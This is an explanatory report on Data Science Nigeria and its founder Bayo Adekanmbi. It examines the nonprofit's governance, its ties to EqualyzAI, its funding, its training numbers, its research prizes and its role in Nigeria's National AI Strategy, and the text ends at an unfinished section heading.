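# Data Science Nigeria and its founder Bayo Adekanmbi: AI training, research and policy work

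## What is Data Science Nigeria, and who runs and funds it?

Data Science Nigeria (DSN) is a nonprofit organisation in Lagos that trains people in artificial intelligence (AI), does applied research, and builds AI systems for governments, charities and companies. Olubayo (Bayo) Adekanmbi, then a senior executive at the telecoms company MTN Nigeria, founded it in late 2016 and is now its chief executive. It began as a few free courses and now has about a hundred staff and an income of more than $3 million a year. It helped the federal government write Nigeria's National AI Strategy.

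Much of the public record about DSN comes from DSN itself, through its website, annual report, and press statements that Nigerian news sites have printed with little change. These sources contain a fair number of figures and names, but much less information about DSN's legal structure and who owns the companies that have grown up around the nonprofit.

### Founding and names

Adekanmbi came to AI through marketing data. In *My Life In Tech*, an interview published by the Nigerian technology site TechCabal in 2019, he said he had studied biochemistry, worked as an analyst in a DNA laboratory and, in 2001, joined a firm that gathered customer data for large companies. He went to MTN South Africa in 2009 as head of analytics and strategy. He began a doctorate at the University of London in 2012 and had the idea for DSN in 2015, while on a scholarship and a two-year break from MTN to finish the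 degree. In October 2016 he returned as MTN Nigeria's chief transformation officer, and he started DSN soon afterwards.

He reasoned that Nigeria had plenty of raw talent but few institutions able to train it, and that people with his education and career had a duty to help. The target was to train a million people in ten years. TechCabal dates the founding to December 2016, although DSN's staff celebrated the organization's eighth anniversary in November 2024.

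For several years DSN was a spare-time project. Adekanmbi recalled in *The former MTN and Airtel executive who wants to democratise AI*, an autumn 2025 TechCabal profile, that he had largely paid for the early work himself. DSN's first big outside project came in 2018, when the Gates Foundation hired it to develop AI products using the people in its network.

Adekanmbi held a full-time corporate job throughout DSN's first five years and then moved to another. Technext's *Olubayo Adekanmbi joins Airtel as chief strategy and sustainability officer* (2022) puts his move from MTN to Airtel Africa, a rival telecoms group, in February of that year. The new job was at Airtel Africa's British headquarters, according to TechCabal's *Airtel Africa poaches Bayo Adekanmbi from MTN to lead its global strategy*.

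When Adekanmbi left Airtel is less clear. By August 2023 he was signing as founder and chief executive of a DSN company with offices in Lagos, London and Dubai, and by autumn 2025 TechCabal was calling him a former Airtel executive. He may well have gone full time at DSN in 2023 or earlier, but the job title doesn't prove it, since he had run DSN alongside a demanding job before.

Data Science Nigeria (DSN) is registered as Data Scientists Network Foundation, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). The report does not name the country of registration. TechCabal described DSN in 2019 as a nonprofit registered in the US, so the two registrations may be one legal body or two. For its fifth anniversary in December 2021, DSN adopted a logo with a world map and presented itself as Data Scientists Network, to suit its plans outside Nigeria. It has since gone back to Data Science Nigeria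 on its website and in its annual report. The name "DSNai" can cause confusion because one of the nonprofit's social media accounts uses it and a separate company also used it.

### Who runs it

In 2019 DSN had a staff of ten. The annual report for 2024/25 has 105 names on its staff list, with teams in Lagos, Edo and Kaduna states. The senior people, as they appear on Data Science Nigeria's *Our Team*, are these:

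| Name | Post | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Olubayo Adekanmbi | Chief executive | Founder; leads the organisation |
| Ife Adebara | Chief technical officer | Language technology; her doctorate covered AI for 517 African languages |
| Oluwatoyin Adekanmbi | Executive director, process and talent | Internal systems, staff development, oversight of large projects |
| Dennis Ebbah | Chief financial officer | Finance; previously at MTN |
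| Chinazo Anebelundu | Director, AI solution delivery | Engineering, data science, mapping and product teams |
| Aanu Oyeniran | Business lead | Partnerships and policy contacts |
| Oluwaseun Nifemi | Technical delivery lead, consulting and services | Projects for foundations and policy bodies |
| Chimaoge Esotu | Technical delivery lead, solutions and training | Training programmes and data platforms |
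| Uche Edwin | Products lead | Product design, including education and governance tools |
| Anthony Soronnadi | Research and innovation lead | Machine learning research |
| Ahmad Ibrahim Ismail | Lead, AI and digital public infrastructure | Shared government systems, such as digital certificates |
| Faiza Sani | Northern Nigeria project lead | Training for women and local-language projects |
| Uyi Okundaye | Digital platforms lead | DSN's operations in Edo State |
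| Temitola Ajekiigbe | Legal manager | Contracts, compliance and data protection |

Anebelundu is the clearest example of DSN promoting its own trainees. She attended its bootcamp in 2019, joined the staff in 2020 and became a director in September 2025, according to Tech Economy's *Data Science Nigeria Appoints Chinazo Anebelundu as Director, AI Solutions Delivery* (2025).

Above or beside this team sits an advisory board of 15. Its chairman is Kirk Borne, chief science officer of the American firm DataPrime. Six members work in universities or hold posts attached to them:

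- Olayinka David-West, dean of Lagos Business School
- Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University
- Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes of University College London
- Frederick Lester, a data strategist at Rutgers University
- Sahalu Junaidu, who directs the computing institute at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria
- Victor Odumuyiwa, acting director of a technology hub at the University of Lagos

The other eight mostly run companies. Stephen Odaibo founded Retina-AI in Houston, Jacques Ludik heads Cortex Logic in Cape Town, Shingai Manjengwa founded Fireside Analytics in Canada, and Alex Tsado co-founded Ahura AI in the United States. Ngozi Dozie is a director of the Nigerian lender Carbon, Uzo Mkparu runs Techscale, Eric Sodomka directs Economachina, and Amina Sambo-Magaji founded She&Tech.

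Several of these advisers come from institutions that DSN works with or receives money from. Its 2024/25 income included about $8,000 from Boston University and $22,000 from University College London. Lagos Business School is working with DSN to carry out the national strategy. Odumuyiwa's hub belongs to NITDA, the government's technology agency, which also contains the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), the unit that publishes the strategy. Such ties are common on advisory boards, which exist partly to provide contacts. But advisers do not normally have the legal power to overrule a chief executive, and the annual report does not list trustees or directors who would have that power.

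### EqualyzAI and the commercial side

In 2019, when DSN had begun consulting for multinationals, Adekanmbi told TechCabal that it needed income beyond grants and sponsorship. Techpoint Africa's *Data Science Nigeria celebrates five years of impact in Lagos and London* (2021), a post that DSN paid for, announced a "dual business model" in which a new company, DSN AI Innovation Limited, would sell AI products in Nigeria and the United Kingdom, and the proceeds would help sustain the nonprofit. The Guardian Nigeria's *DSN to raise one million AI experts for emerging markets* carried the same statement.

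This company was the other "DSNai". In 2023 it and the nonprofit each won a grant in the same Gates Foundation competition, according to Brandcom's *DSN, DSNai Win Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation ‘Global Grand Challenge’* (2023). The nonprofit's grant was for a voice chatbot that gives financial advice to traders and small farmers, and the company's was for software that turns school lessons into video. Even then, the two were not clearly separate. The funder's own record, Grand Challenges' *AI for Education Delivery*, lists Anebelundu as leading the video project for the company, but when DSN promoted her two years later, the announcement credited the award to her team at DSN.

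EqualyzAI, a for-profit company co-founded by Adekanmbi and Adebara, has taken over the commercial role. It builds AI for speakers of African languages. The founders launched it publicly on 21 February 2025, although Tech In Africa puts its founding in January 2023. It launched with three products: a platform for collecting language data, a small language model for financial education in Yoruba and Hausa, and uLearn, which helps teachers write lesson plans and quizzes. (A small language model is similar to the models behind chatbots but needs less computing power, so it can run on modest equipment.) The company also pays members of the public to contribute speech and other data for training its models.

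The two organisations overlap in staff and premises. Adekanmbi is chief executive of both, according to Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Olubayo Adekanmbi*, and Adebara is chief technical officer of both. Uche Edwin appeared at the launch as EqualyzAI's head of products and holds the equivalent post at DSN. Rashidat Sikiru, an engineer pictured at the launch, is on DSN's staff list. The launch took place at DSN's building in Yaba, a district of Lagos, and a photo caption in Oluka's *EqualyzAI launches as a groundbreaking AI language startup in Africa* (2025) places EqualyzAI's office there too.

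DSN and EqualyzAI also overlap in their products. *uLearn* (2025), an entry in a list kept by IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, credits the product to EqualyzAI. DSN's annual report, however, presents uLearn as a DSN product and counts an award to EqualyzAI among DSN's milestones.

These sources don't make clear who owns EqualyzAI. Data Science Nigeria's *Mentions and Media* uses the phrase "our startup", and TechCabal's 2025 profile calls the company a spin-off. Both descriptions would fit a company in which the nonprofit holds shares equally as well as one that belongs to its two founders and grew out of work at DSN. The difference matters because donors pay for DSN's staff, data and research. If DSN is a shareholder, it would benefit financially from EqualyzAI's commercial success. Otherwise, its protection would depend on whatever agreement covers the shared people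 and products, and DSN has not described one in its annual report. It is also unclear whether EqualyzAI replaced DSN AI Innovation or exists alongside it.

### Where the money comes from

DSN received $3,425,216 (about 5.6 billion naira) in its 2024/25 financial year, 85% of it from two American donors. The table shows what the annual report records for the five best-known funders and the work each has funded or supported over the years. The accounts do not break down the amounts by project.

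| Funder | Income in 2024/25 | Work supported |
|---|---|---|
| Google.org, Google's charitable arm | $1,500,000 | DeepTech_Ready, a training programme in advanced digital skills |
| Gates Foundation | $1,394,652 | Health data, African-language speech data, government data platforms |
| Luminate | $176,261 | The Nigeria AI Collective |
| Mastercard Foundation | $20,266 | Learn at Home, remote lessons for school pupils |
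| Microsoft | None listed | AI classes for the public and for government developers |

Google.org's programme runs within Three Million Technical Talent (3MTT), the federal government's digital skills scheme. Google has separately supported beginners' videos in Hausa and a course for women in northern Nigeria. Luminate's grant funds a network that helps carry out the National AI Strategy. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy ("the ministry"), under its minister Bosun Tijani, led the work on that strategy.

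The Gates Foundation has the longest and most varied record with DSN. The foundation's *Data Science Nigeria* (2019) records a grant of $1,346,477 over 32 months to test whether crowdsourcing was a reliable and affordable way to collect data on health services and supplies. According to DSN's website, the foundation also paid for eko360, a system that lets Lagos State officials search and analyse government data. Newer work includes technical support for ten innovators who are combining AI with public digital systems, and a framework for AI governance, for which the foundation's *Data Science Nigeria* (2024) lists $99,820.

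One year's accounts can mislead. The Mastercard Foundation's figure is small, but its large project with DSN, Learn at Home, belongs to an earlier period. That project aimed to reach a million pupils, according to the timeline on DSN's website. The annual report describes Microsoft-supported classes in more than 45 cities that year, yet Microsoft is missing from the list of clients, donors and sponsors. It may have paid in a different year, through another body, or in kind.

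Smaller sums came from the health charity Pathfinder International ($117,261), Tulane University ($70,150) and TikTok ($35,486), among others.

DSN spent $2,295,974 in the same year, leaving $1.13 million unspent. A large multi-year grant received all at once could explain the gap, but the report has no balance sheet to confirm this. More than half of the spending, $1,278,727, is listed in a single line for contracts and consultancy. Contract staff cost another $253,621, international travel $158,590 and project equipment $134,300. Payroll was only $13,052, which can't be the whole cost of 105 people, so the contract lines presumably cover many of them. They probably cover most of the teaching too, since training expenses were $14,461. The expenses include an audit fee of about $260, but no auditor's opinion accompanies the figures.

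DSN has clearly grown since 2019, but the kind of income it receives has changed only slightly compared with what Adekanmbi wanted then. It has ten times the staff, and 99% of its money is listed as "grants and project finance". That category includes both donations and fees for commissioned work, such as TikTok's payment, so DSN earns somewhat more than the remaining 1% suggests. Still, the accounts show no sizeable commercial customer. Any sales by EqualyzAI would be in that company's own books, and DSN lists no income from EqualyzAI for the year.

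## What does it teach and research, and what are the results?

Most of DSN's teaching is free and introductory. Beginners can take a short course at a local hub, watch videos or read an e-book, and a few hundred of the strongest go on to more advanced training. Much of its research is about getting computers to handle Nigerian languages, and three of its papers have won prizes at workshops at large AI conferences. DSN's headline training figures count the people it reaches, so they give little evidence of what those people learned or whether they found work.

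### From free classes to the bootcamp

The annual AI bootcamp is DSN's best-known programme, and most of it takes place before the in-person stage. According to Data Science Nigeria's 2024/25 annual report, people in 2024 began with free AI classes, moved on to preparatory lessons, then competed in qualifying hackathons and worked on projects. From more than 30,000 people, DSN chose 200, or about one in 150, for five days at the University of Lagos, where more than 25 speakers taught them. NCAIR (2026), a compilation of Nigerian AI activity that Adekanmbi helped to produce, describes the in-person stage as free of all expenses for participants.

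In a data science hackathon, entrants usually compete to make the best predictions. The organisers hand out records with known outcomes, such as old loan applications marked approved or refused. Entrants write a program that learns from these records, then use it to predict outcomes that the organisers have held back. Software scores the predictions and ranks the entrants, who can improve their programs and try again. In late 2024, DSN ran a contest on loan approvals for Bluechip Technologies. The 447 entrants submitted 12,731 solutions over 30 days, about 28 each.

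This is a sensible way to pick 200 people from thousands. It tests whether they can build something that works, and it costs little to run. It also favours people who have a decent laptop, reliable electricity and time to keep trying.

The ratio of men to women at the 2024 bootcamp was 70 to 30, so about 60 of the 200 participants were women. DSN calls this ratio "impressive". It also runs programmes for women, including ArewaLadies4Tech in northern Nigeria, which offers mentoring and internships.

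The free classes are much bigger. With Microsoft's support, DSN taught more than 40,000 learners between July and September 2024, in person and online, through partner hubs in over 45 cities. There were five courses:

- data analysis with Excel
- data analysis with Power BI, Microsoft's software for charts and dashboards
- data science and machine learning with the programming language Python
- machine learning with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service
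- app development with PowerApps, another Microsoft product

Only two of the five courses have machine learning in their titles. Learning Excel may well help more people get office jobs than learning machine learning would, but "AI training" overstates what a spreadsheet course teaches. Four of the five courses teach a Microsoft product, which also benefits Microsoft.

### Clubs, hard drives and local languages

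DSN reports more than 100 active learning communities in cities and on university campuses. Beginners can study together in these groups after a course ends, and some groups host classes. DSN also names an AI School of the Year at the bootcamp. Olabisi Onabanjo University won the title and received a library of AI books and materials worth a million naira, or about $600.

Poor internet access makes online learning harder in Nigeria, so DSN collected more than 25,000 publicly available lecture videos from leading foreign universities, copied them to external drives and gave the drives out free. Students can watch the lectures without paying for data. DSN also offers a free e-book for beginners, with 99 examples of how people use AI, which DSN says has been downloaded more than 1.5 million times.

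Language is another obstacle. DSN has made introductory AI videos in Hausa and a series of 40 in Yoruba. The deputy governor spoke at the launch of the Hausa series in Kaduna State. These videos can explain the basic ideas to people who are uncomfortable with technical English, but aspiring programmers will still need English for most software and documentation.

### DeepTech_Ready

DeepTech_Ready, DSN's most ambitious course, started in January 2025. DSN runs the six-month course within 3MTT, with funding from Google.org, and aims to train 20,000 young Nigerians. Participants study online at their own pace, meet mentors in person, work on projects and get help preparing for jobs. NCAIR lists the subjects as deep learning (the method behind most modern AI), language processing, computer vision and the analysis of geographical data.

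Google.org's $1.5 million in DSN's 2024/25 accounts is $75 for each of the 20,000 places, though the true figure could be higher if there were other instalments. A budget near this would pay for very little individual teaching over six months, so the results must depend heavily on how well people learn from recorded lessons.

DSN also trains people who already have jobs. In Edo State, for example, it taught over 350 public servants to analyse and present data, and certified 250 of them.

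### How many people has DSN trained?

The answer depends on what "trained" means. These are the main figures, from largest to smallest:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 850,000+ | DSN, 2025 | All "online & offline learners", apparently since 2016 |
| 40,000+ | DSN, 2025 | Learners in the free classes of July to September 2024 |
| 32,000+ | NCAIR, 2026 | Participants in the bootcamp programme, including its classes and hackathons |
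| 16,500+ | NCAIR, 2026 | Participants in DeepTech_Ready |
| 14,000+ | DSN's website | Members of DSN's community |
| 200 | DSN, 2025 | People who attended the 2024 bootcamp in person |

These numbers cannot be added together, because the free classes are the first stage of the bootcamp and many people are counted in both.

NCAIR's figure of 32,000 people for the bootcamp includes the classes and hackathons in many cities, though NCAIR's heading has them all "at" the bootcamp. Just over 150 people attended the final event. For DeepTech_Ready, NCAIR gives 16,500 people in the text and more than 20,000 in a summary at the front. The larger number matches the programme's target, so someone may have copied the target into the summary. I would use 16,500, which is over 80% of the target, though it may include people who enrolled and didn't finish.

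The claim for the Hausa and Yoruba videos is much less believable. In his introduction to the annual report, Adekanmbi wrote that they had reached more than 100 million people in West Africa. The same report lists 992,080 YouTube views for DSN's learning content, and one person can account for many views. Copies on other platforms or drives could add to this, but hardly a hundredfold. The 100 million is probably a rough estimate of how many people speak the two languages and so could understand the videos.

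DSN's total of 850,000 learners is more plausible, but it must include many people who had only light contact with DSN. The annual report lists 8,500 hours of free face-to-face classes. If 100 people attended every hour and each person came for ten hours, those classes would have reached 85,000 people, a tenth of the total. The rest would have to come from online courses and other materials. DSN has also put the number trained at 500,000, which could be an older count or a stricter one. On its website, DSN credits Learn at Home, its remote lessons for school pupils, with reaching over 8 million learners, nearly ten times the total in the annual report, so the 850,000 evidently leaves out most of those pupils.

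Adekanmbi's original goal was to train a million people in ten years. If DSN started in December 2016, as TechCabal's founding date implies, the ten years end this month. DSN still describes training a million people as its mission. By its own broadest count, it was 150,000 learners short in 2025. The 2024 free classes and a full DeepTech_Ready programme would together add about 60,000, so DSN would have needed to train people much faster to finish on time.

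DSN could have done so through Microsoft. In February 2025 the company promised $1 million to train a million Nigerians in AI by 2026, and named DSN as one of the training providers. NCAIR reports that 350,000 people have since completed training in the first phase of Microsoft's work with the government, but does not say how many of them DSN trained.

If "AI talent" is defined more strictly, as someone who can build a working AI system, the best evidence is the hackathon results and the longer courses, which involve thousands or tens of thousands of people. Ten bootcamps the size of the 2024 event would bring only 2,000 people through the final week. I think DSN has introduced a very large number of Nigerians to AI but is nowhere near having produced a million specialists.

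### Do trainees learn more or find better jobs?

For 3MTT as a whole, NCAIR reports over 3,000 paid internships and more than 15,000 graduates linked to jobs, through a partnership with another federal scheme. Some DeepTech_Ready participants may be among them, but NCAIR does not count them separately. It also gives no job or test results for the bootcamp or the free classes. For Microsoft's 350,000 trainees, it counts 43,000 certifications, which suggests that at most about one in eight earned a certificate, and fewer if some people earned several.

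After a demonstration in partner schools, DSN reported that pupils taught with uLearn, the lesson-planning software, performed better. Its account gives no scores or number of pupils, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

Some people have also done well after the bootcamp, such as Chinazo Anebelundu, who rose from participant to director. These cases show that the bootcamp can find able people, but not that it makes them more able, because anyone who beats thousands of rivals in a machine learning contest already had good prospects.

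DSN could test this quite cheaply by comparing the last applicants to get a place with those who just missed one, since the hackathons rank the applicants. The two groups should have similar ability, so if the first group had clearly better jobs two years later, much of the difference would be due to the bootcamp.

### What the researchers study

Data Science Nigeria's *Academic Research* lists 37 papers. Many are about low-resource languages, which have too little digital text or recorded speech to train AI systems well. More than half are about other subjects, such as health, education, fashion, crowdsourcing and mapping events from news reports.

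Some of this work creates data for other researchers to use. NaijaNER covers name recognition in Nigerian English, Pidgin, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. COVNLP contains 3,199 anonymised messages that Nigerians shared during the Covid-19 pandemic, and AFRIFASHION1600 contains images of contemporary African clothing. AfriHG, which DSN's researchers wrote with David Adelani of McGill University, combines two existing news collections to train and test models that write headlines in 16 languages.

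Other papers test whether commercial AI systems are good enough for practical use in Nigeria. One compared three chatbots on everyday financial questions in English and Yoruba. ChatGPT 4.0 did better than ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in all three phases of the test. Another paper describes a system that looks up information about medicines, translates it into Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo and reads it aloud. This could help patients who can't read the leaflet in the box, although a mistranslated dose could harm them.

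### Finding road crashes in newspapers

The paper that won DSN's 2024 prize is about road crashes. Patricia Idakwo, Adekanmbi and two co-authors set out to find where crashes happen by extracting the locations from newspaper reports, so that emergency services could plan better. The technique is called geoparsing, and it normally works like this:

1. Collect news reports about crashes.
2. Run a program that picks out the names of places, a task known as named entity recognition.
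3. Match each name to its coordinates.
4. Plot the results on a map.

The second step is difficult because a program trained mostly on American or British news may not recognise a Nigerian junction or village as a place, so the researchers used models adapted to local names.

Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real locations that it finds. If a batch of articles mentions 100 crash locations and a program picks out 80 names, 60 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. According to NCAIR, the local models improved both scores, but its summary doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of articles.

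Even a perfect program could map only the crashes that newspapers cover. Reporters are more likely to write about a bus crash on a major road than a motorcycle accident in a remote village, so an ambulance service that relied on such a map alone could neglect places that get little news coverage.

### Translating science into Pidgin

DSN's 2025 prize went to *How Effective Are AI Models in Translating English Scientific Texts*, a paper about the failures of AI models in translating scientific English into Nigerian Pidgin. Tens of millions of people speak Pidgin, but translation systems have little scientific writing in it to learn from. Oladipupo, Soronnadi and colleagues (2025) built a new dataset of biological texts in English and Pidgin and used it to compare GPT-4 with four smaller models, some designed for African languages.

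They scored the translations in four ways. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one by comparing runs of words, and chrF does the same with runs of characters. TER counts the edits needed to turn the machine translation into the human one. AfriCOMET is an AI model that estimates how good a human judge would find the translation. Using several measures makes sense because a good translation may score badly on BLEU if its wording differs from the human version.

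The researchers found "significant gaps in model performance" and called for better datasets, more training on scientific text and more work with native speakers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are a dated guide to what AI can do, but researchers can still use the dataset to test newer models.

### African Voices

*African Voices Nigeria*, the 2026 prize paper, describes DSN's largest dataset, which contains about 2,500 hours of speech in four Nigerian languages from 2,865 people, some reading from a script and some talking freely. Ife Adebara is the paper's first author, and several other DSN staff worked on it.

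Speech recognition systems learn from recordings paired with written transcripts. Scripted speech is cheaper to prepare because the transcript already exists. Free speech is more valuable for many purposes because it contains the hesitations, slang and language switching of real conversation, but someone has to transcribe it, which can be slow. A team in Mali that recorded 612 hours of free speech in Bambara found that few speakers could write the language, and even fewer could write it quickly (AfricaNLP, *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing*, 2026).

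African Voices is large for its field. NaijaVoices, another Nigerian collection, has about 1,800 hours from more than 5,000 speakers, according to NCAIR. African Voices has more speech from fewer people, averaging 52 minutes per person against about 20 for NaijaVoices. More speakers usually means a wider range of accents, and the two collections may work best together. DSN's annual report gave a target of 3,000 hours for what appears to be the same project, so the finished dataset is about a sixth smaller than planned.

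The paper's title calls the data "ethically sourced", which should mean at least that the speakers knew what they were agreeing to and were paid fairly. NCAIR repeats the claim but doesn't say what the speakers agreed to or how much they earned. Consent matters more for speech than for most data, because a voice can identify a person and software can now imitate it. Speakers might also feel differently about helping a company such as EqualyzAI, which needs this kind of data, than about helping a nonprofit. EqualyzAI pays people for recordings, but that doesn't show what happened in this project.

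The workshop's published proceedings do not settle the matter, since African Voices is not among their 30 papers. It was presumably one of the 14 presented without formal publication, which is common when researchers want to publish elsewhere later. Other projects describe their methods in some detail. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a smaller speech translation dataset, researchers had 72 people record 250 sentences each, with three recordings of every sentence, and checked a sample from each reader for background noise and unnatural speech.

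### What the prizes are worth

All three research prizes came from workshops:

| Year | Paper | Prize | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Road crash locations | Best paper | AfricaNLP, at ICLR in Austria |
| 2025 | Scientific translation into Pidgin | Didactic award, for a clear explanation | I Can't Believe It's Not Better, at ICLR in Singapore |
| 2026 | African Voices Nigeria | Best paper | AfricaNLP, at EACL in Morocco |

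ICLR is one of the leading conferences in machine learning, and EACL is the European conference on computational linguistics. Workshops take place alongside such conferences but have their own organisers, reviewers and prizes. They are usually easier to get into, and many of their papers report early results. AfricaNLP accepted 44 of the 56 papers it received in 2026. The workshop that honoured the Pidgin paper is for negative results, where methods worked less well than hoped.

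On its website, DSN credits the 2024 and 2025 prizes to ICLR without mentioning the workshops. Readers who know the field would take "Best Paper Award" at ICLR to mean a much rarer prize. NCAIR names AfricaNLP in its text on the 2024 prize, but its table of contents appears to list that prize twice, once as an ICLR award.

ML Anthology's index of Adekanmbi's publications, *Adekanmbi, Olubayo*, lists 19 papers from 2021 to 2025, all of them workshop papers: 15 at ICLR, three at NeurIPS and one at the computer vision conference CVPR. The index doesn't cover every venue, so he may have published elsewhere.

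The prizes are still worth something, because AfricaNLP brings together specialists in African languages, who are probably better judges of a Nigerian speech dataset than most reviewers at a general conference. Workshops also suit DSN's younger researchers, who can get comments on their work and meet people in the field. Four women from DSN won travel grants to present at the Women in Machine Learning workshop at NeurIPS in 2024. The same year, DSN organised a workshop in Dakar at the Deep Learning Indaba, the annual meeting of Africa's machine learning researchers, and reported winning several awards there.

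DSN's website reports 18,945 citations as of March 2026 on Academia.edu, a site where researchers share papers. That would be an average of about 500 for each of the 37 papers it lists, which is extraordinarily high for a list made up largely of recent workshop papers. Academia.edu may be counting something broader than formal citations. A count from Google Scholar or a similar index would be easier to compare with those of other research groups.

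## What part did it play in Nigeria's national AI strategy?

DSN was one of two non-government organisations that the ministry specifically thanked in its first draft of the strategy, and eight of its staff are on the final list of contributors. There is no public account of which parts they wrote. Since then, DSN has received money to help carry out the strategy, built AI systems for state governments and helped produce the official review of the strategy's first two years.

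### How the strategy came about

Calls for a national AI policy go back to at least 2022. In August 2023 the ministry published a white paper on how it would engage leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world to write a strategy. The main event was a workshop in Abuja from 15 to 18 April 2024, with about 120 participants.

Luminate, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two UN agencies were among the workshop's supporters, according to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Ministry’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop to Attract 120 Experts*. DSN was not a supporter, so the ministry probably thanked it later for work rather than sponsorship.

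The first public draft, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), has an appendix on how the workshop ran. Participants split into eight groups, on subjects such as talent, infrastructure, ethics and safety. They then worked through four steps:

1. Agree on a vision for AI in Nigeria by 2030.
2. Set measurable goals for each group's subject.
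3. Choose projects to meet those goals, and list the resources, risks and people involved.
4. Draw up a timeline, with measures of progress and someone responsible for each project.

The groups presented their work to one another after each step, which helped them to spot overlaps.

The August 2024 draft organised the work of eight groups into five main parts, or "pillars", but it was unfinished. The pillars' names in the main text differ from those in a diagram near the end, and the foreword page is blank. Although the groups had drawn up timelines in April, the draft's implementation plan has four headings with nothing under them.

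The ministry took comments and held expert reviews and online meetings until January 2025, according to the OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). Tijani then launched the strategy in Lagos in April (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*). The current version came out on 19 September 2025, just over two years after the white paper.

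### What is in it

The strategy covers 2025 to 2029 and has three broad goals: economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. The final version keeps the five pillars of the 2024 draft, which gives these as the main proposals:

| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | National centres for high-performance computing; computing clusters that take less than half their power from the national grid; tax breaks for investors |
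| Ecosystem | Support for startups; centres of excellence; incentives for foreign experts to work in Nigeria |
| Adoption | AI plans for individual industries; more open government data; a national research fund; changes to school and university courses |
| Responsible and ethical AI | An expert group on ethics; national ethical principles; an ethical assessment of AI projects before launch |
| Governance | An independent regulator; a national policy framework; a system for managing risks |

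The boldest target is to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, with women making up half. According to the draft, Nigeria has over 200 million people, 70% of them under 30 and 42% under 15. That leaves about 56 million aged 15 to 29. Even if only half of them have or want jobs, meeting the target would mean training about 20 million people. By April 2026, NCAIR put the total reached by AI skills programmes of every kind at 700,000.

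The strategy also has a target of cutting unemployment by five percentage points through this training. The draft gives no starting unemployment rate and doesn't explain how AI skills would create so many jobs.

### Status and criticism

The strategy is government policy but not law. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists it as adopted on the day of publication and calls it a "living document". The same organisation's overview of Nigerian rules describes it as non-binding. Six months later, in March 2026, Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported that it was ready for rollout but still needed final approval from the National Assembly. No such approval appears to have been announced by early December.

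Approval would give the strategy more political weight, but companies using AI would still be subject to existing laws on data protection, cybercrime, copyright and competition. The proposed regulator would presumably need its own law, and several AI bills are pending.

Nigeria has been slow to set up new AI institutions. By February 2025, its cabinet had approved a National AI Trust meant to guide AI investment and development. Tijani presented the vision for it in London sixteen months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*.

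Published criticism has focused on money and enforcement. RegTech Africa's *National AI Strategy Draft* objected in 2024 that the draft had no clear purpose and did not explain how the government would allocate resources. The first complaint seems too harsh, since the draft has a full page of objectives, but the second was fair because the implementation plan is empty. The draft's own risk table lists a funding shortfall as medium likelihood and high impact.

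Funding remained a problem after the draft. Balogun, a journalist at BusinessDay, reported that *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* found Nigeria's implementation strong, citing local-language models and support for promising projects, but found its committed funding inadequate.

Ochube (2026) argued in *Ambition without architecture* that the lack of binding AI legislation would cause growing harm. Adaramola is more favourable in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* and sees the strategy's governance proposals as a sign that Nigeria strongly supports regulation. But creating a regulator would require passing a law and paying staff, which is much harder than proposing one.

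The ministry does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Tijani came closest to addressing the funding question in November 2026, when he was still minister. He said that the government could carry out reforms and invest in the foundations for AI, but that businesses would have to build growth on them (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*). He also pointed to a $2 billion investment in 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. That is a serious commitment to internet access, but it wouldn't pay for an ethics group or a regulator.

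### What DSN contributed

In the 2024 draft, the ministry said it particularly appreciated the support of five organisations, listing Lagos Business School first, Data Science Nigeria (DSN) second and then three government bodies. TechCabal later described this as special recognition of DSN's part in drafting the strategy. The ministry's word was "support", which could mean writing, research, running the workshop or all three. In its annual report, DSN presents the strategy as a partnership with the ministry, Lagos Business School and others.

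The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with a list of 151 contributors. Nine entries are from DSN, but they cover eight people because Adekanmbi appears twice, once among the other participants and once at the head of a block of DSN staff at the end. DSN has more people on the list than any other organisation. Huawei has seven, and Microsoft and Meta have five each.

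DSN's team appears in a block at the end of the contributor list, which suggests that someone added them separately. The block includes DSN's finance chief, legal manager and business lead as well as technical staff, so some of the work may have been administrative. However, the list does not reliably show how much anyone did, since Lagos Business School, which the ministry thanked first, is not among the contributors' affiliations.

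The credits don't show who wrote the text either. They list Tijani for "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NCAIR, for "modelling", neither of which normally means drafting. Many of the charts in the 2024 draft carry the note "compiled by authors", but the draft doesn't name them.

Alex Tsado appears to be the only person publicly named as the leader of a pillar. Noir Press, a small news site, reported that he led the work on infrastructure. Tsado sits on DSN's advisory board, as does another contributor, Victor Odumuyiwa. But the list affiliates Tsado with Alliance for AI and Odumuyiwa with the University of Lagos, so DSN can't claim their work as its own.

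The 2024 draft mentions DSN in a few places. It describes the EduAI Hub, a research network on AI in education that DSN manages with the University of Lagos, as part of a $20 million programme with Canadian and Swedish funding. A chart of Nigerian AI organisations lists DSN as an innovation hub and "DSNai" as a data collector. Anyone familiar with Nigerian AI could have written these passages, so they don't show that DSN helped draft the strategy. The draft also relies heavily on management consulting frameworks, which a business school or a former telecoms strategist like Adekanmbi might use, but this is only weak evidence of who wrote it.

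The ministry thanked DSN ahead of government agencies, so DSN probably did a good deal of work on the strategy rather than just attending a workshop. But no passage in the draft can be traced to DSN, and the evidence falls well short of showing that DSN or Adekanmbi wrote the strategy.

### The Nigeria AI Collective

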